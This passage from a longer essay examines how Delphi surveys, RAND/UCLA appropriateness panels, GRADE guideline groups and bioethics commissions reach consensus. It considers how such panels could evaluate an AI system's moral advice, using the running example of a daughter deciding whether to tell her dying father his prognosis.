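A panelist who thought that overtreatment disregards patients' wishes could have denied that the definition reflects autonomy and then agreed that it is related to respect for autonomy, without changing her beliefs. The second statement is also much weaker, since almost any decision about a patient's treatment is related to respect for autonomy.

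The panelists disagreed about autonomy during the discussion. One thought it should govern all the other principles, while others wanted to limit it to medically appropriate options. Both sides could accept the new wording, so the final consensus does not show that dispute.

Revision removed even more from the question about professional ethics. The original described overtreatment as occurring when oncologists prioritize treating the cancer, believing they are following their specialty's ethics, despite limited evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms for older adults. One panelist asked what "limited" meant. The two replacement questions described cases with either no evidence at all or evidence that the harms outweighed the benefits. The panel agreed on both of these clearer cases, but the survey no longer covered the harder case of limited evidence, which DuMontier and colleagues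 themselves describe as the usual situation with new treatments for older patients.

The word "reflects" was ambiguous, and clarifying it probably revealed agreement that already existed. The new agreement still has value, but it isn't evidence that discussion persuaded anyone.

The panel's failure to agree on justice is more informative, because panelists could not agree even on the weaker wording. Many thought justice was too broad for these definitions. For example, overtreating one patient can use up resources that others need, but the survey was only about individual patients. Panelists agreed more readily on a specific injustice. In the first round, 11 of the 13 agreed that undertreatment can happen when doctors fail to consider older patients fairly for treatments that would help them as much as they would help younger patients.

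Organizers can separate changes of opinion from the effects of rewording by asking the old question alongside the new one. Suppose 7 of 12 panelists agree that the AI's answer respects the father's wishes. After a discussion, the organizers change "respects" to "takes into account", and 11 agree. If they also repeat the original wording and 8 agree, one of the four added votes came from the discussion and three came from the new wording.

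### One vote among sixteen academics

*Standards of practice in empirical bioethics research* (Ives, Dunn and colleagues, 2018) describes how 16 academics from five European countries wanted to agree on standards for research that combines social science data with ethical analysis. They replaced Delphi's anonymous questionnaires with two and a half days of discussion in 2015, because most of them were working in a second language and could not assume that they all understood the key terms in the same way. They then voted online, where nobody could watch the others vote. The four organizers drafted the wording and also had votes.

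A standard needed 80 percent of the vote, or 13 of 16 votes, to pass. Fourteen of the 15 standards passed the first vote. The other, which called for "explicit and robust ethical argument", got only 12 votes. It defined ethical argument as an attempt to convince someone of a position with reasons. The organizers changed the term to "normative analysis", which could also mean suggesting improvements to a position or breaking down a complex issue to understand it better. The revised standard passed with 13 votes.

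The broader statement reached consensus with just one more vote than the version that had failed. Some members still thought that work which does not try to convince anyone of anything is not normative at all, and Ives and colleagues acknowledge that the standard remains in dispute.

The outcome also depended on the threshold. Twelve of 16 is exactly 75 percent, so the original wording would have passed under DuMontier and colleagues' rule. Two questions that passed in their first round had 77 percent agreement and would have failed under the 80 percent rule.

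Much of what the academics agreed on easily was procedural. They disagreed about what it means to combine data with ethics, but 15 of 16 accepted that researchers should state their own view of it. They also dropped a planned category of standards for conclusions, because the drafts were either too prescriptive or repeated other standards. A panel writing criteria for AI moral answers could easily end up agreeing mostly on procedure too. Its members might all agree that a good answer considers how the father would feel and what the daughter would have to live with, but never settle what she should do. Such criteria might be good enough for judging an answer's reasoning, but they would not help much in judging its verdict.

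### Persuasion, conformity and people who leave

Even when the question stays the same, a panelist who moves toward the median may be following the group, because panelists can still see how many people hold a view when they can't see who holds it.

Dalkey's experiments in 1968 could partly separate learning from conformity because the questions had known answers. Students estimated quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, saw the group's median and quartiles, and estimated again. How much they changed their answers depended on how far they were from the group's median and from the truth. The effect of distance from the median looks like conformity, although it can be sensible to trust a group that may know more than you do. The effect of distance from the truth suggests that people who knew more changed their answers less. With a moral question, an evaluator can measure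 only the distance from the median.

Agreement also increased more than accuracy did. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the spread of opinion narrowed with each round in most cases. But in the 1969 report, the group medians were only slightly more accurate in the second round than in the first.

Dalkey also tested whether feedback helped more than simply answering again. One group answered 20 questions again a day later without seeing anyone else's answers, and its medians improved on nine questions and worsened on nine. In a group that did see feedback, they improved on eight and worsened on five. In another experiment, with half an hour between rounds, a group without feedback improved on four and worsened on seven. Dalkey credited the feedback, which is plausible, but the differences are small. When the first group received feedback in a third round, it improved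 on six questions and worsened on six.

He found that most kinds of feedback beyond the basic statistics were "at best ineffective". But the extra feedback in these experiments consisted of more opinions, not hard information, so the finding doesn't show that a moral panel can do without reasons. Students were unlikely to learn much from each other's thoughts about African telephones. The ethicist, however, might never have considered the nurse's point that families often run out of time. If he sees just the scores, nothing could change his mind except the number of people who disagree with him.

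It also matters whose scores the panelists see. If the nurses see only other nurses' scores, they may settle on a shared view while the gap between them and the ethicists remains. If everyone sees one median for the whole panel, two or three former patients may drift toward the professionals who outnumber them. Showing a separate median for each group would at least show who moved toward whom. The organizers could also ask panelists why they changed a score. An answer like "I hadn't thought about his will" is a better sign than "I seemed to be the only one", which suggests the panelist was conforming to the group.

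A panel can also move toward consensus because people leave. Shang reports that between 0 and 92 percent of panelists drop out of classic Delphi surveys, and warns that if dissenters are the ones who leave, the result is a false consensus. Suppose 13 of 20 panelists (65 percent) think the AI's answer is acceptable. If four of the seven who disagree don't return the next questionnaire and nobody changes their mind, agreement still rises to 13 of 16, or 81 percent, which is enough to pass an 80 percent threshold.

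Reminders and short gaps between rounds should help keep people on the panel. Organizers can also compare the first-round scores of panelists who left with those of panelists who stayed, and report agreement as a share of the original panel. Dropout did not affect DuMontier and colleagues' result, since all 13 panelists answered both questionnaires.

### Reporting standards

Complaints about how people run Delphi surveys are nearly as old as the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaire methods.

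Researchers have since drawn up checklists for reporting these studies. ACCORD covers consensus methods in biomedicine, and DELPHISTAR covers Delphi surveys in the health and social sciences. Authors who follow them describe, among other things, how they chose the panel, how they defined consensus and what happened in each round. Khodyakov and colleagues point out that reporting checklists don't cover how to plan a good survey or judge a published one, and their RAND manual includes a separate tool for judging quality.

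DuMontier and colleagues followed an older set of recommendations, CREDES, and described how they had changed their questions. Without that description, readers would have seen the number of failures fall from six to two and probably credited the discussion. Evaluators who use a Delphi panel to grade AI answers should publish the exact wording of every question in every round and the number of people who answered it.

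## How guideline panels rate, discuss and rate again

In a Delphi survey, panelists can read each other's comments but can't ask each other what they meant. Many panels that write medical guidelines meet face to face instead. Some still keep the scoring private, so members can hear each other's reasons without announcing their scores to the group.

The nominal group technique is one way to do this. Participants first write down their own ideas about a question. A moderator then takes one idea from each person in turn until all the ideas are on a list. After discussing the list, participants rank or rate the ideas individually, and the organizers combine the scores. A nominal group could work out what a good answer to the daughter should consider. Taking turns would also bring in ideas from a former patient who rarely speaks in meetings.

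In the RAND/UCLA method, panelists rate a list that the organizers have already written. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the method in the 1980s to measure how often doctors performed procedures on patients who didn't need them and how often they failed to offer them to patients who did. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains that randomized trials were often missing or too general to show what a particular patient needed, so the researchers combined the available evidence with expert judgment. They called a procedure appropriate if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost.

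### Before the panel meets

The organizers start by reviewing the research, so that every panelist works from the same evidence. If there are no good trials, they include weaker studies. Panelists may need five to ten hours to read the review.

The organizers also write the list of scenarios, or "indications". For a heart surgery panel, a scenario might specify how severe the patient's chest pain is, which arteries are blocked and how well the heart pumps. The scenarios should cover a wide range of patients without overlapping, and each should be specific enough for one rating to fit every patient it describes.

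In the daughter's case, the organizers could vary whether the father has refused the news once or many times, whether he has weeks or months to live, and whether he has made a will. That makes eight scenarios, and the panel would rate the same AI advice in each.

The organizers could also check the eight ratings for consistency. If the advice to stay silent scored lower when the father had refused many times than when he had refused once, they could ask the panel why. A Spanish heart panel met again to discuss 90 possible inconsistencies among some 2,000 scenarios. Most were borderline cases, where a small shift by one or two panelists would have changed the result, and the panel unanimously agreed to change some of them. This check is especially useful for moral questions because it doesn't need an answer key.

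Some medical lists have had more than 3,000 scenarios. Practiced panelists rate 150 to 200 an hour, or one every 18 to 24 seconds. They can probably work this fast because neighboring scenarios often differ in only one detail. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants took about four times as long over a trolley problem when asked to reflect. Nobody could give a considered judgment of a page of moral advice in 20 seconds, so a panel on AI answers needs a much shorter list.

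Panelists do the first ratings alone, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. The organizers ask them for their own best judgment, not a guess at what other experts would say. A 1 means that the harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the opposite. A 5 can mean that the two are about equal or that the panelist can't judge. A moral panel would do better to have a separate box for "can't judge", so that organizers can distinguish panelists who hold the moral view that silence and disclosure are equally good from those who don't know enough about the father to decide.

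### The meeting

The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member receives a sheet showing how many people gave each score, with the member's own score marked. The moderator's sheet shows who gave which score.

The moderator's main job is to find out whether people scored a scenario differently because they disagree about it, or because someone was tired or misunderstood it. Fitch and colleagues suggest asking the whole table whether people are thinking of different patients, or whether any of the high or low scorers would like to explain. They advise against asking one person why their score differed from everyone else's. The nurse who gave a 3 can therefore explain her score if she wants to, whereas the version of Delphi that Helmer-Hirschberg described would require her to defend it.

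If panelists have been picturing different patients, they can split the scenario and rate each version separately. For example, half of them may have imagined a father who said "don't tell me" once in an emergency room, and the other half a father who has said it at every appointment. Splitting the scenario is a better repair than changing "reflects" to "related to", as was done in the overtreatment survey, because it keeps both cases on the list and makes the questions more precise.

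After discussing a group of scenarios, the panelists individually score all of them again, including those on which they haven't changed their minds. The moderator tells them at the start that they don't have to agree.

The early developers of Delphi feared that face-to-face discussion would bias a panel. Fitch and colleagues think a good moderator can largely prevent this. But this gives the moderator a lot of power, since they also decide which disagreements get the most time. Fitch and colleagues also advise organizers to avoid panelists who are domineering or have rigid views on the subject. Excluding people with rigid views is risky for a moral panel. Someone who believes it is always wrong to lie to a dying man may look rigid, but the panel should hear their view.

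Their advice on when to move on would also need to change. They tell the moderator to suggest moving on when no scientific evidence could resolve a disagreement. On the daughter's question, that would end the discussion just as the panel reached the moral disagreement. A moderator could instead move on when nobody has a new reason to offer.

### When a panel counts as divided

The organizers classify each scenario by the median of the second ratings and by whether the panel disagreed:

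- Appropriate: a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- Inappropriate: a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement.
- Uncertain: everything else, including any scenario on which the panel disagreed.

Under the classic rule for nine-member panels, a panel disagrees if at least three members give a score from 1 to 3 and at least three give a score from 7 to 9. The rule is awkward for other panel sizes because three members are a different share of each panel. A group of European panels planned to require three members at each end for panels of eight to ten, which is 38 percent of an eight-member panel but 30 percent of a ten-member one.

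Researchers in Madrid therefore developed a formula that works for any size. It uses the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, known as the interpercentile range or IPR. The midpoint between those two percentiles shows where the ratings are centered, and its distance from 5, the middle of the scale, is the asymmetry index or AI (nothing to do with artificial intelligence). The panel disagrees if the IPR is larger than a threshold called the IPRAS:

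IPRAS = 2.35 + 1.5 × AI

The threshold for disagreement is lowest when the ratings center on 5, where a wide spread is more likely to mean that some people favor something and others oppose it. Ratings that center on 8 have to be more spread out to reach the threshold.

Suppose two panels of nine rate the AI's advice to the daughter, and both have a median of 7. When a panel's nine ratings are sorted from lowest to highest, the 30th percentile lies four tenths of the way from the third rating to the fourth, and the 70th lies six tenths of the way from the sixth to the seventh.

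| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 |
| Median | 7 | 7 |
| 30th percentile | 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 | 7.0 |
| 70th percentile | 7 + 0.6 × 1 = 7.6 | 7 + 0.6 × 1 = 7.6 |
| IPR | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Midpoint | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| AI (distance from 5) | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| IPRAS | 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 3.40 | 2.35 + 1.5 × 2.3 = 5.80 |
| Result | 3.8 > 3.40, so uncertain | 0.6 < 5.80, so appropriate |

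An evaluator who reported only the median would give the advice a 7 in both cases. The means would differ, but the first panel's mean of 5.7 could also come from nine people who all found the advice mediocre.

The result also depends on how the organizers define disagreement. RAND researchers tried several definitions before settling on the classic rule. A strict one required at least one score of 1 and at least one of 9. By that definition, the first panel did not disagree, because nobody gave a 1, so the advice would count as appropriate.

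The researchers chose the numbers in the Madrid formula, 2.35 and 1.5, to match the results of the classic rule as closely as possible, rather than deriving them from a theory of how much dissent should matter. In an early test, the two methods differed on 96 of 5,566 scenarios.

In one of Fitch and colleagues' examples, eight of 12 panelists give scores from 1 to 3 and the other four give a 7 or 8. Under the classic rule this is disagreement, so the scenario is rated uncertain. Under the formula, the IPR of 3.5 is just below the threshold of 3.78, so there is no disagreement and the scenario is rated inappropriate. Fitch and colleagues think the formula generally gives the more logical result. But if a third of a panel thinks a piece of moral advice is good, calling it inappropriate hides a minority that an evaluator should know about. "Uncertain" can be misleading too, because it covers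 both a split panel and one on which everybody gave a 5. Publishing all the scores would avoid both problems.

### Acceptable answers and required ones

Some RAND/UCLA panels add a third round to rate whether the appropriate procedures are also necessary. A procedure is necessary if it would be improper not to offer it and it has a reasonable chance of giving the patient more than a small benefit. The panel again uses a scale from 1 to 9, and a procedure is rated necessary if its median is at least 7 without disagreement.

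The same distinction could help with moral advice, where several answers may be acceptable. A panel might find it appropriate for the daughter either to stay silent for now or to tell her father gently. It might find only one thing necessary, which is that she reply truthfully if he asks her outright. An AI answer could then pass with either recommendation, but would fail if it told her to lie.

### Whether another panel would agree

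Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran three panels on coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three on hysterectomy. Each panel had nine members from several specialties, picked at random from experts nominated by specialty societies. The three panels on each procedure rated the same scenarios independently.

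| Question | Agreement among the panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is revascularization inappropriate? | 94 to 96 percent | 0.52 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 70 to 88 percent | 0.51 |
| Is revascularization necessary? | 92 to 93 percent | 0.83 |

The first two kappas are almost the same even though the heart panels agreed much more often. Calculating back from the kappas gives an expected chance agreement of about 90 percent for the heart panels and about 54 percent for the hysterectomy panels. The heart panels' figure would be that high if they rated very few scenarios inappropriate.

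Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's ratings to real patients who had had the procedures. The share of cases rated inappropriate varied twofold depending on which panel's ratings they used, and the share rated necessary varied by 20 percent. They concluded that the method is "far from perfect". It may be useful for comparing populations, but doctors should not use the ratings alone to decide how to treat an individual patient.

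By the same reasoning, a panel is better suited to comparing two AI systems over hundreds of answers than to deciding what one daughter should do. The same panel would have to grade both systems, because changing the panel alone might double a system's failure rate.

The nearly identical kappas for inappropriate use give little support to Fitch and colleagues' suspicion that panels are most reliable when they have solid evidence, as the heart panels did. If that suspicion is right, panels on moral questions may do worse. The heart panels' higher kappa for necessity is more encouraging. It suggests that panels may agree better on what an answer must include than on what makes it unacceptable, but it is only one result for one procedure.

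*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) also found moderate agreement. Three deliberately different panels rated 2,894 scenarios, with a weighted kappa of 0.53. Weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. A panel made up entirely of eye specialists rated surgery inappropriate in 0.4 percent of scenarios, while two mixed panels, one of which worked by mail, did so in about 7 percent.

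Clinical trials can sometimes also test the validity of a medical panel's ratings, but not a moral panel's. In 1984, a panel rated surgery to clear the main artery in the neck when only one randomized trial existed. Fitch and colleagues report that six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. Those scenarios covered only about 30 percent of the operations surgeons performed, so the trials left most of the panel's practical advice untested.

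### From evidence to a recommendation

A median score doesn't show how firmly a doctor should recommend something, or why. Many guideline organizations handle this with GRADE, which stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Their panels fill in an evidence-to-decision table, which lists the considerations that bear on a recommendation. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* calls for an explicit judgment on each one, along with the evidence for it. Here is an invented example for the daughter's case:

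| Consideration | Judgment on staying silent for now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | He keeps the calm he asked for | His words, as she reports them |
| Harms and burdens | He may not settle his affairs, and she has to keep a secret | Experience of nurses and former patients |
| Certainty of the evidence | Low | Panelists know of no study of families like this one |
| Values and preferences | People differ widely | Surveys such as the one in Los Angeles |
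| Acceptability | Some relatives may object | Panelists' experience |

The table doesn't show how the panel should weigh a calm summer against an unsigned will, but a reader who rejects the recommendation can use it to see which judgment they disagree with.

In *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel uses these judgments to make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. If the certainty of the evidence is low, the recommendation is conditional except in special circumstances. The *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* adds that a recommendation is more likely to be conditional when people's values vary or are uncertain. Based on the table above, a panel could make only a conditional recommendation for silence.

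GRADE also defines the strength of a recommendation by what informed people would choose, which is close to the idea of an endorsable answer. In the *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow's Milk* guideline, a strong recommendation means that most fully informed people in the situation would want the treatment and only a small proportion would not. A conditional one means that the majority would want it but many would not. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of chronic lung transplant problems has a stricter definition of a strong recommendation, which "all or almost all" informed people would follow. An AI evaluator could similarly ask raters what informed people would choose. A former patient who would want silence for himself might still predict that many informed families would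 choose differently.

When a recommendation is conditional, clinicians should help each patient make a decision that fits the patient's values. The AI system told the daughter not to tell her father for now. A GRADE panel might agree that silence is better but still find that answer too firm. It might prefer an answer that explained both options and helped her choose between them based on what she knew of him.

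GRADE's rule about low certainty works less well for moral requirements. No trial could show that it is wrong to lie to a dying man who asks for the truth, but a panel might reasonably want to say so firmly. Evaluators who borrow GRADE should apply the rule only to claims that depend on facts, such as how patients react to bad news.

### Committees and votes

Guideline organizations have clearer rules for reviewing evidence than for discussing it. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) noted that researchers had paid much less attention to how groups interpret evidence and build consensus. It proposed no standard for group process because its committee could not think of one that would suit every group.

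The current manual of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England, has rules about who takes part in decisions. In NICE's *Decision-making committees*, a committee for a single topic usually has 13 to 15 members, including at least two lay members with the same status as the professionals. The chair's main qualification is skill in running groups, not knowledge of the topic. Expert witnesses can answer questions but can't vote, and they should not influence the wording of recommendations. Someone evaluating an AI system could treat the developer's staff as expert witnesses, who would explain how the system works but not grade its answers.

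When evidence is limited, guideline committees generally rely on informal consensus. *A demonstration of using formal consensus methods within guideline development* describes how a NICE committee tried formal consensus instead for a guideline on feeding newborn babies intravenously. The team drew 28 statements from ten published guidelines, and the committee rated them in two rounds.

The World Health Organization (WHO) prefers consensus, which its *Introduction to guidelines* defines as general agreement, with room to record minor disagreements in the guideline's remarks. If a panel can't reach consensus, it can pass a recommendation by a two-thirds majority. Suppose the two panels that rated the advice to the daughter voted on it, and everyone who had rated it 7 or higher voted yes. The second panel would approve it with seven votes out of nine, while the first would have five votes, one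 too few. The chair can choose between an anonymous vote and a show of hands. A show of hands could change the first panel's result if just one person was reluctant to dissent in public.

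## How ethics committees and national bioethics commissions reach a joint text

An ethics committee or a national bioethics commission produces a single document, usually a recommendation with reasons. A member who disagrees has to get the wording changed, sign anyway or dissent openly. By contrast, a RAND/UCLA panelist who gives the AI's advice a 3 can keep that score to the end, even if the other panelists disagree.

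### Eleven commissioners and their reasons

In 1972, a whistleblower revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in poor African American men in Alabama. Congress responded by creating the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which worked from 1974 to 1978 and recommended rules for research on people. Its eleven members, five of them researchers, came from many fields but did not act as delegates of outside groups (Capron, 2017, *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*).

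The commission's staff director described its routine in *Michael Yesley*, a 2004 interview for an oral history by the US Department of Health and Human Services. For a topic such as research on prisoners, the commissioners first asked what researchers were doing in prisons, what sociologists had learned about prison life, and what philosophers thought. Members and staff discussed the material around one large table, and the members settled on recommendations. Then they tried to write a rationale, which was usually far harder than agreeing on the conclusions. Yesley remembered many meetings with skilled philosophers spent looking for a rationale.

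Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, noticed the same thing. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes his report that the commissioners usually agreed even on quite detailed recommendations, but that "they could not agree why they agreed about it". The Catholics justified the recommendations with Catholic principles and the humanists with humanist ones.

The commissioners also did much of the writing, which is rare on federal commissions. Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, recalled in HHS's *Albert Jonsen* that members drafted sections, criticized one another's drafts and rewrote them. Someone who disliked a sentence could propose another, so members could work toward agreement by revising the wording.

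Congress had also asked the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects for the basic principles behind the rules. The commissioners sketched them at a four-day retreat in February 1976, then spent two years shortening the draft, finishing with an editing session around the typewriter at Jonsen's home. *The Belmont Report* (1978) names three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

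People who could not agree on their reasons could all sign the Belmont Report partly because it doesn't rank its principles. Jonsen said a reviewer should ask about each principle in turn and settle conflicts case by case. The commissioners acknowledged in the report that the principles would not always resolve a problem beyond dispute.

### Reasoning from clear cases to unclear ones

Jonsen and Toulmin thought the commission had rediscovered casuistry, an old method that starts from particular cases instead of a general theory. They defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Applied to the daughter's question, it works roughly like this:

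1. Find cases that almost everyone judges the same way. A doctor should tell the truth to a patient who asks for his diagnosis and has a treatment to choose. A visitor should not blurt out a diagnosis to a patient who has begged not to hear it.
2. State the reason that makes each case clear. People are entitled to the facts they need for their own decisions, and nobody should force unwanted news on someone who gains nothing from it.
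3. List how the new case differs from the clear ones. The father has no treatment to choose, but he may have affairs to settle. The person deciding is his daughter, who has to live with him and with the secret.
4. Decide which clear case it resembles more closely in the respects that matter.
5. Give a verdict, say how confident you are, and say which change in the facts would reverse it.

The father's case looks closer to that of the patient who begged not to know, as long as the father means his refusal. If he asks outright, his case becomes more like the other one. The AI's answer followed the same pattern without naming any cases.

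Critics object that the choice of clear cases can determine the verdict. A panelist whose relatives always received bad news on behalf of their elders might start from a different case, such as one where a son keeps a prognosis from his mother and everyone admires him for it. Fewer than half of the Korean American respondents in Los Angeles thought a doctor should tell the patient, so an evaluator can't assume that the first doctor's case is clear to everyone. Critics also say the method has no way to check the intuitions it starts from.

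### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same pattern in courts, where judges have to decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues who disagree with them about basic values. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he calls their solution an "incompletely theorized agreement". They agree on who wins and on a narrow reason, and leave the deeper theory open. One person may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake and another because it might yield a medicine, but both can support the same law.

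Sunstein's best example is the US Sentencing Commission. Its seven members could not agree on which crimes deserved more punishment, and they had no evidence on how small changes in a sentence affect crime. They therefore based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given, and justified particular departures from those averages on narrow grounds. Sunstein admits that they may have built past ignorance or prejudice into the rules. A cancer guideline based in the same way on what Chicago physicians did in 1961 would have required doctors to withhold the diagnosis from patients.

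People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Sunstein's example is people who know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. *The Belmont Report* is partly an agreement of this kind, but the commission's rules for prisoners and children settled more specific questions.

Many of the advantages he lists are about helping people live together. Judges who avoid grand theories show respect for one another's convictions, and the losing side loses a case without being told that its whole outlook is wrong. These are good reasons for a court or a hospital to work this way, but they don't make its verdicts more likely to be right, and someone grading an AI answer needs to know how likely a verdict is to be right.

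Sunstein's one argument that bears on truth is that people can know something is so without knowing why, as they know that slavery is wrong before they have a theory of it. Agreement between a Catholic and a humanist also seems reassuring, but only if their different principles led them to the verdict, so that a mistake in one set would not affect the other. By the end of his time with the commission, Toulmin suspected that members were using principles to reconcile a conclusion they had already reached with their other commitments. If so, their agreement rests on shared intuitions about the case, and the variety of reasons adds little support.

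### Carrying a verdict to a new case

An evaluator will usually want to apply a panel's verdict to more than one conversation. Sunstein describes how this works in law. When a new case shares some features with a decided one, a judge must find a low-level principle that explains the earlier decision and also covers the new case. For example, courts had held that an employer may not fire someone for agreeing to serve on a jury. To extend this to a worker who refuses to lie under oath, a judge needs a principle such as "employers may not require employees to commit crimes".

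Without any shared principle, the agreement has nothing to carry it over. Suppose a lawyer, a chaplain and a grandmother all agree that the daughter should stay silent for now. The lawyer's reason is that the father has refused the news. The chaplain thinks the news would hurt him and change nothing, and the grandmother thinks families should carry bad news for their elders. Here is how they might judge some related cases:

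| Case | Lawyer | Chaplain | Grandmother |
|---|---|---|---|
| The father refused the news and has no treatment to choose | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| A mother did the same | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| The father never said what he wants | Tell | Silent | Silent |
| The father refused the news but has a treatment to choose | Silent | Tell | Silent |
| The father asks outright | Tell | Silent | Silent |

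The panel reaches the same unanimous verdict on the first two cases but splits on the other three. An evaluator who had recorded the first verdict and the reasons for it could have predicted every split, whereas one who had recorded only the verdict would have expected agreement on all five cases.

The National Commission ran into this limit in its report on children. The commissioners had agreed on many questions about children, but those agreements did not settle what to do about research that poses more than minimal risk to a child and offers that child no benefit, but might be urgently needed to stop a disease such as polio. Jonsen called this almost a dead end, because such research seemed to go against all their principles. They decided to wait for a real case and then consider its urgency and the likelihood of harms and benefits.

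*The Belmont Report* lasted longer than its writers expected. Yesley had thought of it as an add-on, but later saw people keep citing it while the commission's other reports were neglected. Its practical guidance is narrower than its principles, however. Jonsen pointed out that the section on justice deals only with how researchers select their subjects, because that was where the commission had seen abuse. The report does not discuss researchers who profit from patents, or studies that wealthy countries run in poor ones. He wanted to add sections on such issues, which would have required new judgments about what justice means in those cases.

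### Ethics consultation in hospitals

Hospitals can't wait two years for a text. When staff, patients and families disagree about what to do, they can ask for an ethics consultation. Fox, Myers and Pearlman (2007), in *Ethics Consultation in United States Hospitals*, found that small teams handled consultations at 68 percent of the hospitals that offered them, full ethics committees at 23 percent and individual consultants at 9 percent. One consultant can come to the bedside the same afternoon. A full committee brings more points of view, but it is harder to assemble, and a frightened family may not want to face a dozen strangers.

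Ethics consultants can recommend an answer or help the people involved find one. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the main professional body in the United States, favors an approach between these two, which it calls "ethics facilitation" in its *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation*. The consultant identifies which values conflict and helps the parties reach a resolution within the range of ethically acceptable options. The consultant should not impose a personal view or accept an agreement outside that range.

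In the daughter's case, a facilitator would find out exactly what the father said and when, ask the doctors whether any decision depends on his knowing, and explain which options are acceptable. If the family agreed to lie to him when he asked directly, the facilitator might say that this was unacceptable. The AI's answer partly met this standard, since it told the daughter to check that he still meant his refusal. But it made a recommendation before learning much about him.

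Facilitation still requires the consultant's own moral judgment, because somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends. Consultants differ on such questions. In a 1993 JAMA study, Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking asked ethics consultants about life-prolonging treatment for hypothetical patients in a persistent vegetative state, who are awake but show no awareness. The recommendations for the same patients varied widely.

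Professional background may explain some of the variation. In a later survey, members of ASBH and of the Society for Medical Decision Making judged the same two cases. In one, more than 60 percent of the ASBH members said the patient alone should decide, while members of the other society were almost evenly split between the patient alone and some kind of group. In the other case, both societies thought doctors should discuss stopping treatment with the family but the family should not decide alone. Neither survey shows how consultants would have differed after meeting the patients and families. Such meetings might reduce the differences by filling in missing facts, or increase them if each consultant asked different questions.

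### One study, 43 clinics

Research ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards, decide whether a study may go ahead. In the United States, they apply federal regulations that Jonsen thinks reflect the substance of *The Belmont Report*. Comparing their decisions therefore tests how far shared principles and detailed rules lead different committees to the same verdict.

Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) sought approval for a study that only observed ordinary care at 43 primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, as they report in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*. One site exempted the study from review, although it did not qualify. Ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a review by the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. Two sites picked at random would have treated it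 the same way about 56 percent of the time.

The sites disagreed mainly about how closely to examine the study, and only one turned it down, so the figures don't show a deep moral split over whether it should go ahead. But someone who consulted only the board that rejected it would have concluded that it was unethical. An AI developer who asks only one committee about an answer risks being misled in the same way, however carefully that committee explains its decision.

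### What members have agreed to

A *consensus verdict* can arise in several ways that look the same in the final text. Benjamin distinguishes complete consensus, in which members agree on both the conclusion and the reasons, from overlapping consensus, in which they agree only on the conclusion. Members may also compromise or agree to accept the result of a vote.

The British committee on human fertilization that Mary Warnock chaired included members with opposing views on embryo research. It recommended allowing the research, but only for the first 14 days after fertilization. That limit gave each side part of what it wanted, although some members still dissented. In 1991, an American ethics committee on organ transplants gave medical benefit and fairness equal weight in its policy, but wrote that its members disagreed about the right balance. Both recommendations may be sensible public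 policy, but they are weaker evidence of an endorsable answer, because some members who supported them would have given a different answer if asked alone.

Commissions have a practical reason to seek unanimity, because their only power is persuasion. This can push them towards wording that every member can accept. When the President's Commission wrote about access to health care in 1983, most of the staff wanted to refer to a right to care. Most of the commissioners did not, and the report referred to society's obligation to provide access. Critics thought this deprived poor patients of their strongest language for demanding care.

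The bioethicist John Arras, who sat on a bioethics commission, said it was hard for a commission not to do "paint-by-numbers ethics", according to the foreword to *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives*, a collection of essays on such commissions. Members can usually agree that people's welfare matters and that those affected should have a say, and then recommend a procedure for settling the rest. *Bringing in the controversy* describes something similar in Swedish, Swiss and Dutch ethics committees on animal biotechnology. They kept mostly to practical and technical matters, where they could reach consensus, and left little room for dissenting views.

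### Does the agreement count for anything?

Jonathan Moreno defended a role for consensus in his book *Deciding Together* (1995). He calls his position "bioethical naturalism" and uses sociology and social psychology to study how groups actually come to agree. He contrasts consensus with compromise. *Deciding Together? Best Interests and Shared Decision-Making in Paediatric Intensive Care* explains that in Moreno's model, participants come without a fixed agenda and are open to entirely new perspectives. Moreno accepts that some disputes are too entrenched for this, and that compromise is then the best anyone can hope for.

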